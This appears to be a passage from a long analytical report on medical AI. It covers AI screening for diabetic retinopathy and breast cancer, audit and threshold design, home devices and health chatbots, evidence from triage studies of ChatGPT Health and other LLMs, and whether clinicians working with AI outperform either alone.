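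Three such systems have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. In the trials summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, they detected about 87% to 96% of cases that needed referral, with specificity of about 88% to 94%.

Letting AI clear people is easier to justify in retinopathy screening than in breast screening, because the next test is only a year away and the software seems to miss mainly the less advanced cases. *Bengaluru med-tech firm's AI system demonstrates high accuracy*, in The New Indian Express, reports on an independent evaluation with the UK National Health Service that covered about 1.2 million images. One company's system had 87% sensitivity for all retinopathy that needed referral, and about 97% for the proliferative stage, the most advanced. It was one of eight systems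 in the final analysis, and the article relies heavily on the company's account.

The alternative to AI is also often no eye examination. As few as 20% of people with diabetes in the US have the recommended yearly examination, according to The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access*. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that in ACCESS, a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, 100% of those offered AI screening at their diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral and education. If most people take the AI examination, a tool that misses one case in ten will still find far more disease than a standard examination that only one person in five has.

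### When the photograph is too poor to judge

Small pupils, cataracts and dirty lenses can spoil a photograph of the retina. Staff usually take another one, use drops to widen the pupil, or refer the patient to a specialist. The Johns Hopkins programme described in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) referred patients after either a positive or a non-diagnostic result.

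This rule protects patients, but it can use up the specialist time that the software was meant to save. IDx-DR could grade the images of 96.1% of patients in its main trial. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies in which the share of ungradable images ranged from 0% to 58.3%. In one US programme that used IDx-DR, 35% of images were ungradable. At that rate, a clinic would refer at least a third of its patients because of ungradable images alone, unless better photographs or pupil-dilating drops solved the problem.

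In one trial that Tran and colleagues describe, primary care staff, most of whom had never photographed a retina, got usable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt and 97% when they used drops as needed. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports more recent results from routine primary care, where 93.6% of screenings succeeded, only 1.56% required drops, and 27.2% led to a referral.

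It is more dangerous when the software doesn't recognise a poor image and clears the patient. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested a Danish system, RetinaLyze, at ten general practices. The software rejected no images, but human quality checkers judged 18.6% of them ungradable. It detected retinopathy in 14 of the 19 images that showed it, a sensitivity of 73.7% (confidence interval 51.2% to 88.2%). Without the poor images, sensitivity was 80.0%.

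The study was small, and RetinaLyze is an older type of program that looks only for red spots on the retina. We therefore can't learn much from the results about the FDA-cleared systems. But they show why a service should have people check a sample of images for quality, even if the software also checks image quality.

Krogh and colleagues also report that 98.3% of the images the software cleared had no retinopathy. That figure is high partly because 94.3% of all the images had none. The eye specialists also noted other findings in 96 of the 183 patients, including cataracts and possible signs of glaucoma. Some were minor, but a clinic that replaces the specialist's visit with a photograph may miss such findings.

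### Whether referred patients attend

A referral prevents blindness only if the patient goes to the appointment. Leigh and colleagues combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as after usual care (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Results varied widely between the studies, and the team rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

Much of the benefit may come from how clinics organised the referrals. Some clinics phoned patients to book appointments or sent them reminders. Two of the studies also compared patients the AI had referred with patients who had only been told to have a routine check, and people are more likely to go if a test has just found a problem. In ACCESS, 64% of the patients the AI referred attended, compared with 22% of those told to have a routine check.

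A trial in Rwanda separated the effect of speed from these other influences. It used AI to identify 275 people who needed referral, then randomly assigned them to hear the result immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Attendance was 51.5% with the immediate result and 39.6% with the delayed one. A human grader in the clinic could also give immediate results, but few clinics have one.

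A larger trial in Tanzania, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, had similar results. According to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), 35.9% of people who needed referral after AI-supported screening attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. This is a clear improvement, but nearly two-thirds still hadn't attended.

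At that rate, a tool with 90% sensitivity would get only about 32% of people with the disease to a specialist within eight weeks. Raising sensitivity to 99% would increase this to about 36%, while raising attendance to 50% would increase it to 45%. Clinics with attendance this low would do better to spend money on transport and phone calls than on a more accurate tool.

*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most studies of AI for retinopathy measure accuracy rather than patient outcomes. There is therefore less evidence on whether patients keep their sight.

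### Getting more from a routine mammogram

AI can also use a routine mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer later, even if radiologists have found nothing wrong. Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that an AI-based tool can determine a woman's risk* (2026) describes a tool tested on data from nearly 96,000 women in Australia. Nearly one in ten women in the top 2% of risk scores were diagnosed with breast cancer within four years, although their screening result had been clear.

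The top 2% would be about 1,900 women, nearly 190 of whom developed cancer. Offering them all extra scans might find some of these cancers earlier, but about 1,700 women would be scanned and worried without being diagnosed with cancer in that time. The study shows that the tool can identify women at high risk, but it does not show that extra scans would help them.

*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes another programme, in which a service for disadvantaged patients used Mirai, a free AI model, to select women for faster assessment. The researchers first ran the model on more than 114,000 old mammograms to find a threshold that would identify enough high-risk women without overloading the clinic, according to ecancer's *AI helps accelerate breast cancer diagnosis for high risk women*.

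Letting Mirai fast-track women is much safer than letting it clear them. If it gives a low score to a woman with cancer, she misses the faster assessment but can still have the ordinary one. The main risk is that too many false alarms fill the fast appointments and make other women wait longer.

### Choosing a threshold and checking that it still works

A service that lets AI clear people must first decide how many missed cases it will accept. Investigators sometimes start from a target reduction in workload instead. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists a study in which investigators chose the threshold in advance to exclude about half of all examinations. This makes the reduction in workload predictable but sets no limit on missed cancers.

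Tests on old images can help a service choose how many examinations to leave unread, but the results may not hold at another service. In a simulation reported in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, leaving the lowest-scoring 60% of mammograms unread would have missed none of the cancers found at screening, and leaving 70% unread would have missed 0.3%. In AITIC, the AI cleared 64% of examinations, which contained 11 of the 198 cancers (5.6%) found by ordinary double reading.

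The type of image may explain much of the gap. The simulation used only digital mammograms, while nine of AITIC's 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The known misses were about one in 1,000 cleared examinations with tomosynthesis and one in 5,400 with digital mammography. Workload figures alone would not have revealed this difference, because Transpara cleared a similar share of both types. Eleven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the difference may arise because radiologists see more on tomosynthesis.

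Each service therefore needs to test the threshold on its own images and monitor it after launch. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old mammograms from the UK, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the threshold had to change. A sudden shift in the share of people cleared is a useful early warning because staff can see it within days.

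Services should also check results separately by age, ethnicity, breast density and type of scanner. They should compare AI with human readers in the same group, because human detection rates also vary between groups. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening*, ordinary double reading detected 10.2 cancers per 1,000 in older women and 6.2 in younger women.

A software update can change all of these results. Before installing one, a service can run the new version on a stored set of its own images, including those of women who later had interval cancers, to see which known cancers it would clear.

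### Why an audit has to be large

The most direct way to check the software's decisions to clear people is to have radiologists read a random sample of the examinations it cleared. Missed cancers are rare, so a small sample may contain none. In AITIC there were 11 known cancers in 19,917 cleared examinations, or about 0.55 per 1,000. If r is the rate of missed cancers, the chance that a random sample of n cleared examinations contains none is about e^(−n × r).

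| Cleared examinations in the audit | Cancers expected at AITIC's rate | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding none if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.3 | 76% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 58% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 33% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 6% | 0.4% |

An audit of 1,000 examinations would find no cancers a third of the time even if the software had started to miss twice as many. Finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations, more than five times the rate in AITIC.

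A programme would need to audit about 16,400 cleared examinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is 82% of the examinations AITIC cleared in 22 months. If two radiologists read each one, the audit would also use up 82% of the readings saved.

Retinopathy screening is much easier to audit because misses are more common. In the Danish study, 5 of the 291 images that the software cleared showed retinopathy, so an audit of 300 cleared images would usually find several misses.

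Breast programmes can make an audit more efficient by sampling more cases with scores just below the threshold, where missed cancers are likely to be more common. They would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate, and could still overlook a fault that gave some obvious cancers very low scores. A small random sample of the lowest-scoring cases could help detect such a fault.

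Tracking interval cancers covers everyone the software cleared and requires far fewer readings. The programme compares its list of cleared women with a cancer registry, and radiologists recheck the images of those later diagnosed. But the count isn't complete until the next screen is due, which is two years later in Córdoba. By then, faulty software could have cleared thousands more women.

### When to stop clearing people

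A programme should decide before launch when it would suspend AI clearing. In the audit of 16,400 examinations, for example, about nine cancers would be expected at AITIC's rate, and about 18 would suggest that the rate had doubled. The programme could suspend clearing if the audit found 15 or more. It could also suspend clearing at once if the share of people cleared moved outside a set range, or if an updated version cleared known cancers that the old one had flagged.

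If a programme stops using AI to clear low-risk images, radiologists must resume reading them. In a programme the size of Córdoba's, that would add about 1,800 readings a month with double reading. A programme that had already given up those radiologists could not do this quickly, and its managers would have a strong reason to explain away a bad audit. Programmes should therefore keep enough capacity to resume these readings, or an agreement with another service, until several years of interval cancer data are available.

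## The case for use at home

Someone who uses a diagnostic tool at home acts on the result alone, and often nobody else learns what happened next. A screening service that lets AI clear people, by contrast, can later check those people against a cancer registry. Supporters of home use accept that seeing a clinician would be safer, but they argue that many people can't see one when they need advice.

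### What people would do otherwise

People were looking up their symptoms long before chatbots existed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that web searches have sometimes helped patients understand their health and take a more active part in consultations. But the information online is scattered and inconsistent, and results that list severe or unlikely diseases first can make people anxious. A chatbot combines the information into one answer, adapts it to the user's details and answers follow-up questions.

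More than 40 million people already ask ChatGPT a health question every day, according to OpenAI figures cited in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Most of them could have typed the same question into a search engine, so web search is one fair comparison for chatbots.

The other comparison for home use is with waiting, because a person with chest pain at two in the morning, or in a country with few doctors, may wait to see whether it passes. A tool that is often wrong could still help this person, but it could harm someone who would otherwise have gone straight to hospital.

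Suppose 100 people at home have an emergency, a tool correctly tells 80 of them to go to hospital, and everyone follows its advice.

| | Would have gone anyway | Go after using the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people tend to wait | 40 | 80 | 40 more |
| Most people tend to go | 90 | 80 | 10 fewer |

The tool is equally accurate in both rows. Even in the first row, 8 of the 40 people who would have gone to hospital stay at home because of the tool. The benefit also shrinks if people who are inclined to wait ignore advice to go. The case for home use is therefore strongest where people have the least access to care, provided they can act on the advice.

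### Devices that check for one condition

Some home tools check a measurement or photograph for signs of a single condition. A smartwatch, for example, can shine light into the wrist and detect the pulse from changes in blood flow. If the intervals between beats are irregular, the software may notify the wearer of possible atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke.

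In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) monitored 419,297 Apple Watch users who reported no history of atrial fibrillation. Over about four months, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received a notification of an irregular pulse. The investigators then posted them a patch that records the heart's electrical activity for up to a week. Of the 450 people who returned a usable recording, 34% had atrial fibrillation.

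That figure probably understates the watch's accuracy, because atrial fibrillation can come and go and people started wearing the patch an average of 13 days after the notification. When the watch sent another notification while the wearer had the patch on, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. The study can't show how many cases the watch missed, because people without a notification didn't get a patch. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the notifications prevented strokes.

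Apple added a high blood pressure notification to its watch in 2025. The software looks for signs of high blood pressure in 30 days of pulse data, but the watch doesn't give a blood pressure reading. Apple intends the feature for adults aged 22 or over who have no diagnosis of high blood pressure and aren't pregnant. In Apple's own validation study, sensitivity was about 41% and specificity about 92%.

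Suppose 10,000 people use the watch and 20% of them have undiagnosed high blood pressure. The watch would correctly notify about 820 people, wrongly notify about 620 and miss nearly 1,200. About 14% of the people who received no notification would still have high blood pressure. False alarms do little harm, because Apple asks people who get a notification to measure their blood pressure with a cuff for a week and show a doctor the results. The greater danger is that people who get no notification assume their blood pressure is normal and stop checking it.

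Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, reviewed nine small studies of apps that assess phone photographs of moles. One of the most studied, SkinVision, had about 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity for cancers and precancerous changes. If 30 of 1,000 users had either, the app would flag 24 of them and miss 6, but it would also flag about 213 people who had neither. Each of those 213 would need a clinician to look at the mole, and some would have it cut out. Newer apps may be more accurate, but in the reviewed studies clinicians, rather than ordinary users, had often chosen the moles and taken the photographs.

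Each of these tools performs one task with one kind of data, so investigators can measure its accuracy and makers can specify what the user should do after a result. The watch notifications are easier to justify than the skin apps because an ECG patch or a blood pressure cuff can check them cheaply and safely.

### Chatbots that take symptoms in free text

People can ask a chatbot about any health complaint, so they may want to know what the problem might be and how soon to get help. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Users can upload medical records and connect apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal.

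OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). People can nevertheless type in their symptoms and ask whether to go to hospital, so its actual role may be wider than its stated purpose. (The rules for such consumer products are a separate matter.)

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) attributes 40 million daily users to ChatGPT Health. But OpenAI published that figure for ChatGPT as a whole, days before the health product launched, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026). The number of people who use ChatGPT Health for urgent decisions could be far smaller.

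### The Oxford study: chatbots against ordinary searching

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people make better decisions than they would with their usual sources. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

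The investigators randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The investigators also gave the LLMs the full text of the scenarios directly.

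| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right place to seek care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Over 40% | About 43% |

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* provides the control group's figure for naming a condition. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right place to seek care. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

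This is strong evidence that access to a capable chatbot didn't by itself help people in 2024, because the comparison was randomised and the control group did what people normally do. It is weaker evidence that chatbots are dangerous. In the University of Oxford's statement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Payne warned that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". That is true of individual answers, but LLM users chose where to seek care about as well as people who searched the web.

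The LLMs alone also chose the right place only 56.3% of the time on average, so even perfect communication would have left many wrong decisions. Under the strict scoring, a participant who chose an ambulance when the doctors preferred the emergency department was wrong, although that error would rarely harm the patient.

The participants weren't ill. They received £2.25 to act out a written case, and may have tried less hard than someone in pain. A real patient can also press on the sore place to answer a new question, while a participant had only the text. But the text already contained the details that mattered, which real patients may not think to mention. Real use could therefore produce better or worse results.

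### What went wrong in the conversations

Accuracy fell in two stages. The LLMs named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

The first loss came largely from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details a doctor would have asked for. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could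 get.

The second loss happened because users couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the LLMs' suggestions at random.

The LLMs also made errors that more information wouldn't have prevented. In two conversations, the LLM began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another, it recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line to someone in the UK. But some participants, including one with a kidney stone scenario, noticed that a conversation had gone wrong and corrected it.

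The most worrying example involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room. It told the other, who had written that the headache came on suddenly, to go to the emergency room. Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences", in an article The Star reprinted as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

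One pair of conversations can't prove that this word caused the difference, because an LLM may answer identical messages differently. If it did, GPT-4o was right to give the word weight, since a sudden onset is a classic warning sign of a bleed. GPT-4o failed in the other conversation, where it advised rest without first asking how the headache had started.

Standard tests of LLMs didn't predict these problems. An LLM could score over 80% on multiple-choice medical questions about the same conditions while participants using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores in each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants.

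### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues at Oxford collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three LLMs they tested. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but say it is unclear whether higher test scores will help real users. A better model could ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned and recommend one clear action. More medical knowledge alone wouldn't achieve this, because the older models already had nearly all the knowledge the scenarios required.

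No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with current models. The closest match is a randomised trial listed by Veeva, which republishes trial registrations. The trial compares people in China who use the LLM DeepSeek with people who use a search engine, and measures self-diagnosis and decisions about care.

A large study has tested one possible remedy, letting the software lead the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults on the Google Health app either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions of an agent that followed set steps to prepare them for an appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better matched to the patient's circumstances than the chatbot's. Participants who used the agents also more often felt prepared and knew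 what to ask.

The results suggest that structure helps, but the study didn't test whether people identified their condition or chose the right place to go. Every group also used AI, so the study can't show whether a chatbot is better than a web search. Web search has changed since 2024, when few search engines put an AI summary above the results. A repeat of the Oxford study would now partly compare one LLM with another.

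Symptom checkers, which usually ask a planned series of questions, provide some favourable evidence. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of both what patients intended to do and what care they used. After using the tool, patients were less uncertain and used care more appropriately. This supports asking questions in a planned order, but the result doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers whatever the user types.

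### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the product itself between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, producing 960 responses, and varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

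Three doctors used clinical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer, and ChatGPT Health did worst on the least and most urgent of these.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
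| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

News reports give different failure rates for the non-urgent cases. TechTarget reports 35%, but the study's tables show that ChatGPT Health got 35.2% of these cases right. It was too cautious in the other 64.8%, which *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (Lin, 2026) correctly rounds to 65%.

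The version without test results is closer to home use, and ChatGPT Health did much worse on it. It recommended seeing a doctor in 95.3% of the non-urgent cases, compared with 34.4% when the message included results. Some of this caution may be reasonable. In the scenario of a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, the guideline answer was to monitor at home, but ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 responses. Many doctors would also want to see a patient who was bleeding.

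### What the 52% figure covers

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from 64 responses to just two scenarios. It under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of four clearer emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it recommended emergency care in all 128 responses.

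Counting both sets together gives a failure rate of 17%. That isn't the rate for real emergencies either, because the investigators chose the cases to test particular abilities rather than sampling them from people who had asked for help. The test shows that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency that was still developing, but not how often this happens.

The asthma case shows how such a miss can look reassuring. A 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly high. This is a warning sign because someone breathing fast should clear more carbon dioxide than usual, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

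Other people's opinions also affected the advice. In vignettes where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the message included a remark playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that most of these shifts were towards less urgent care. This matters at home, where the only other person present may be a relative who says "it's probably nothing".

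Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether a crisis helpline alert appeared when patients mentioned suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the alert appeared in all 16 responses when the patient's message contained only symptoms and in none of 16 when the message also contained test results. Girish Nadkarni, a senior investigator, said in Mount Sinai's statement that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The published counts suggest that they had little relation to risk, which would also be a serious fault in a safety feature. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not.

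### How the answer format affects the result

The Mount Sinai study used prompts unlike an ordinary chat. ChatGPT Health was told to use only the information in the message, state its confidence, and choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product, and that it continually updates the model.

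Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the first version, from March 2026, they used their own scenarios and argued that the format was to blame rather than the models. In a later revision, they added the original vignettes and reached a more cautious conclusion.

For the revision, they gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also had an LLM rewrite each vignette in a patient's style without changing the facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. The table shows the results for the four vignettes on which the 52% figure is based.

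| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 21% |

The failure rate with free text was thus close to the original headline figure, but every failure was a recommendation to be seen soon, in most cases the same day, rather than to stay at home or wait for weeks.

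In the case of the diabetic patient without test results, advice to see a doctor the same day was often marked wrong. The models typically answered that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. But the scale has no level for "today". Level C means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and level D means going to the emergency department now. The two LLMs that scored the answers had instructions to judge the main recommendation and ignore the "if" part, so they often chose C. The correct answer was D, so C counted as under-triage. However, a patient who followed the advice and found high ketones would have gone to the emergency department that day.

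When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time. A letter leaves out the condition attached to the advice, which improved the score here. In the paper's earlier experiment, with a different asthma scenario, answering by letter lowered the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers.

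This is a good reason not to treat 52% as a stable property of chatbots, but it doesn't explain away the original failures. ChatGPT Health chose the letter C itself, so no judge had misread its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. Its answers might have changed in free text, as those of some other models did, but nobody has shown this. And because the models gave a new answer in each format, the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

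The six models did poorly on the asthma patient without test results in every format. They recommended immediate emergency care in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt, and in 2 of 12 when the prompt used the patient's wording and required a letter as the answer. The original three doctors had relied on asthma guidelines, but the doctor who checked the scoring didn't agree that this patient clearly needed the emergency department, so part of the measured failure reflects disagreement among doctors.

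Neither study let the conversation continue. About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want a test in which the patient's replies are written in advance, so that the model can ask questions before it decides. That would be a fairer test of the chatbot, but the Oxford results suggest it could overstate how well the chatbot works with real users, who often leave things out and don't always act on good advice.

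### False reassurance and needless alarm

A web search for "wheezing" returns general pages, and the reader has to decide which ones apply. A chatbot's answer refers to the user's own symptoms, so its reassurance may be more convincing. One Oxford participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

A conditional answer is safer than plain reassurance only if the user checks the condition. Someone who reads "see a doctor today, or go to hospital if your ketones are high" may remember only the first half and have no ketone strips at home. The most useful answer would put the emergency instruction first and give a time limit for checking.

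Excessive caution is also a problem. If one in a hundred of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day sought an appointment they didn't need, clinics worldwide would get 400,000 extra requests a day. The Oxford study found no significant evidence that LLM users considered their cases more urgent than the control group did, but the Mount Sinai results suggest that a newer product may be more cautious about minor complaints.

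As with a classifier's threshold, reducing one risk tends to increase the other. But a person at home can't see how cautious a chatbot is, and its maker can make it more or less cautious with an update.

### What a chatbot can't examine

A patient's account can give a chatbot a good deal of information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases. But those doctors had taken the history themselves and knew what to ask, and their diagnoses still differed from the final one in the other 14 cases.

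At home, no clinician listens to the patient's chest or notices that the patient looks grey. A chatbot could not have heard the murmur that Njeri found in the infant in Nairobi. There is also no doctor watching the chat, as there was for every AMIE chat in Boston.

Missing findings make the advice less accurate. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text test, accuracy was 84.7% for vignettes with findings such as blood results and 72.6% for those with only symptoms and history. People can measure some things themselves, such as temperature, pulse or glucose, but only 9% of the answers included a request to take a measurement before deciding.

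### Nobody learns the outcome

When a chatbot conversation ends, the maker usually can't tell whether the user recovered, went to hospital or died. Even very large datasets have this gap. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker, from January to August 2025. The records include what users said they would do next, but not what they did. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on chatbot advice also mostly measured intentions rather than actions.

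The maker may therefore not notice if an update makes the advice worse. It could message users a few days after a conversation, as the investigators in Kenya phoned patients after their visits. But people who had died or were seriously ill would be the least likely to answer, so the replies would make the tool look safer than it was. Linking conversations to later hospital records, with the users' consent, would include these people.

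## Whether clinicians with AI diagnose better than either alone

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no clinician to correct it. In a consultation or a radiology department, a clinician and an AI tool usually work on the same case. Supporters of this arrangement expect each to catch the other's mistakes. Other researchers think it often fails, because a doctor may ignore good advice or drop a correct diagnosis after bad advice from the AI. These researchers would rather divide the work between the AI and the doctor.

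Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who worked on several of the studies below, told Medical Economics that for years he had said "human plus computer is going to do better than either one by itself". He said a trial he helped run had made him think about this more critically.

### What it takes for the pair to win

A clinician and an AI tool are complementary if they diagnose better together than either does alone. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases, the AI in 90% and the pair in 80%. The AI has helped the doctor, but the two are not complementary, because patients would have got more correct diagnoses from the AI alone.

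An analysis of 52 clinical studies found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, according to its abstract, which the health information forum HIFA reproduces in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025). This improvement doesn't show complementarity unless clinicians with AI also outperform the AI alone.

A clinician and an AI can diagnose better together than either can alone only if they make different errors and there is some way to tell who is right when they disagree. In the ten invented cases below, the clinician and the AI get different ones wrong.

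| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 7 |
| AI | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |

The clinician and the AI agree on five of the ten cases and disagree on the other five. If the clinician always knew whose answer to use, the pair would get all ten right. If she tossed a coin at each disagreement, they would average 7.5, which is worse than the AI's score of eight. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly in at least four of the five disagreements.

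Now suppose that the AI's two errors were on cases 3 and 6, which the clinician also got wrong. She could then get at most eight cases right by choosing between their answers. The pair could do better only if discussing a case led them to a diagnosis neither had proposed.

In general, let m be the number of disagreements in which only the AI is right, and c the number in which only the clinician is right. The pair beats the AI alone if the clinician settles more than m ÷ (m + c) of the disagreements correctly. In the example, this is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

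As the AI gets better, a clinician must resolve a larger share of their disagreements correctly to improve on the AI alone. If the AI is right in nine of every ten disagreements, she has to choose correctly in more than 90% of them. She is unlikely to manage this by trusting her instincts, but she could by overruling the AI rarely, and only when she has information it lacks, such as what she heard through a stethoscope.

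### Two early trials with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could also use their normal sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and had an hour to complete up to six cases. The cases described real patients but had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen the answers in training.

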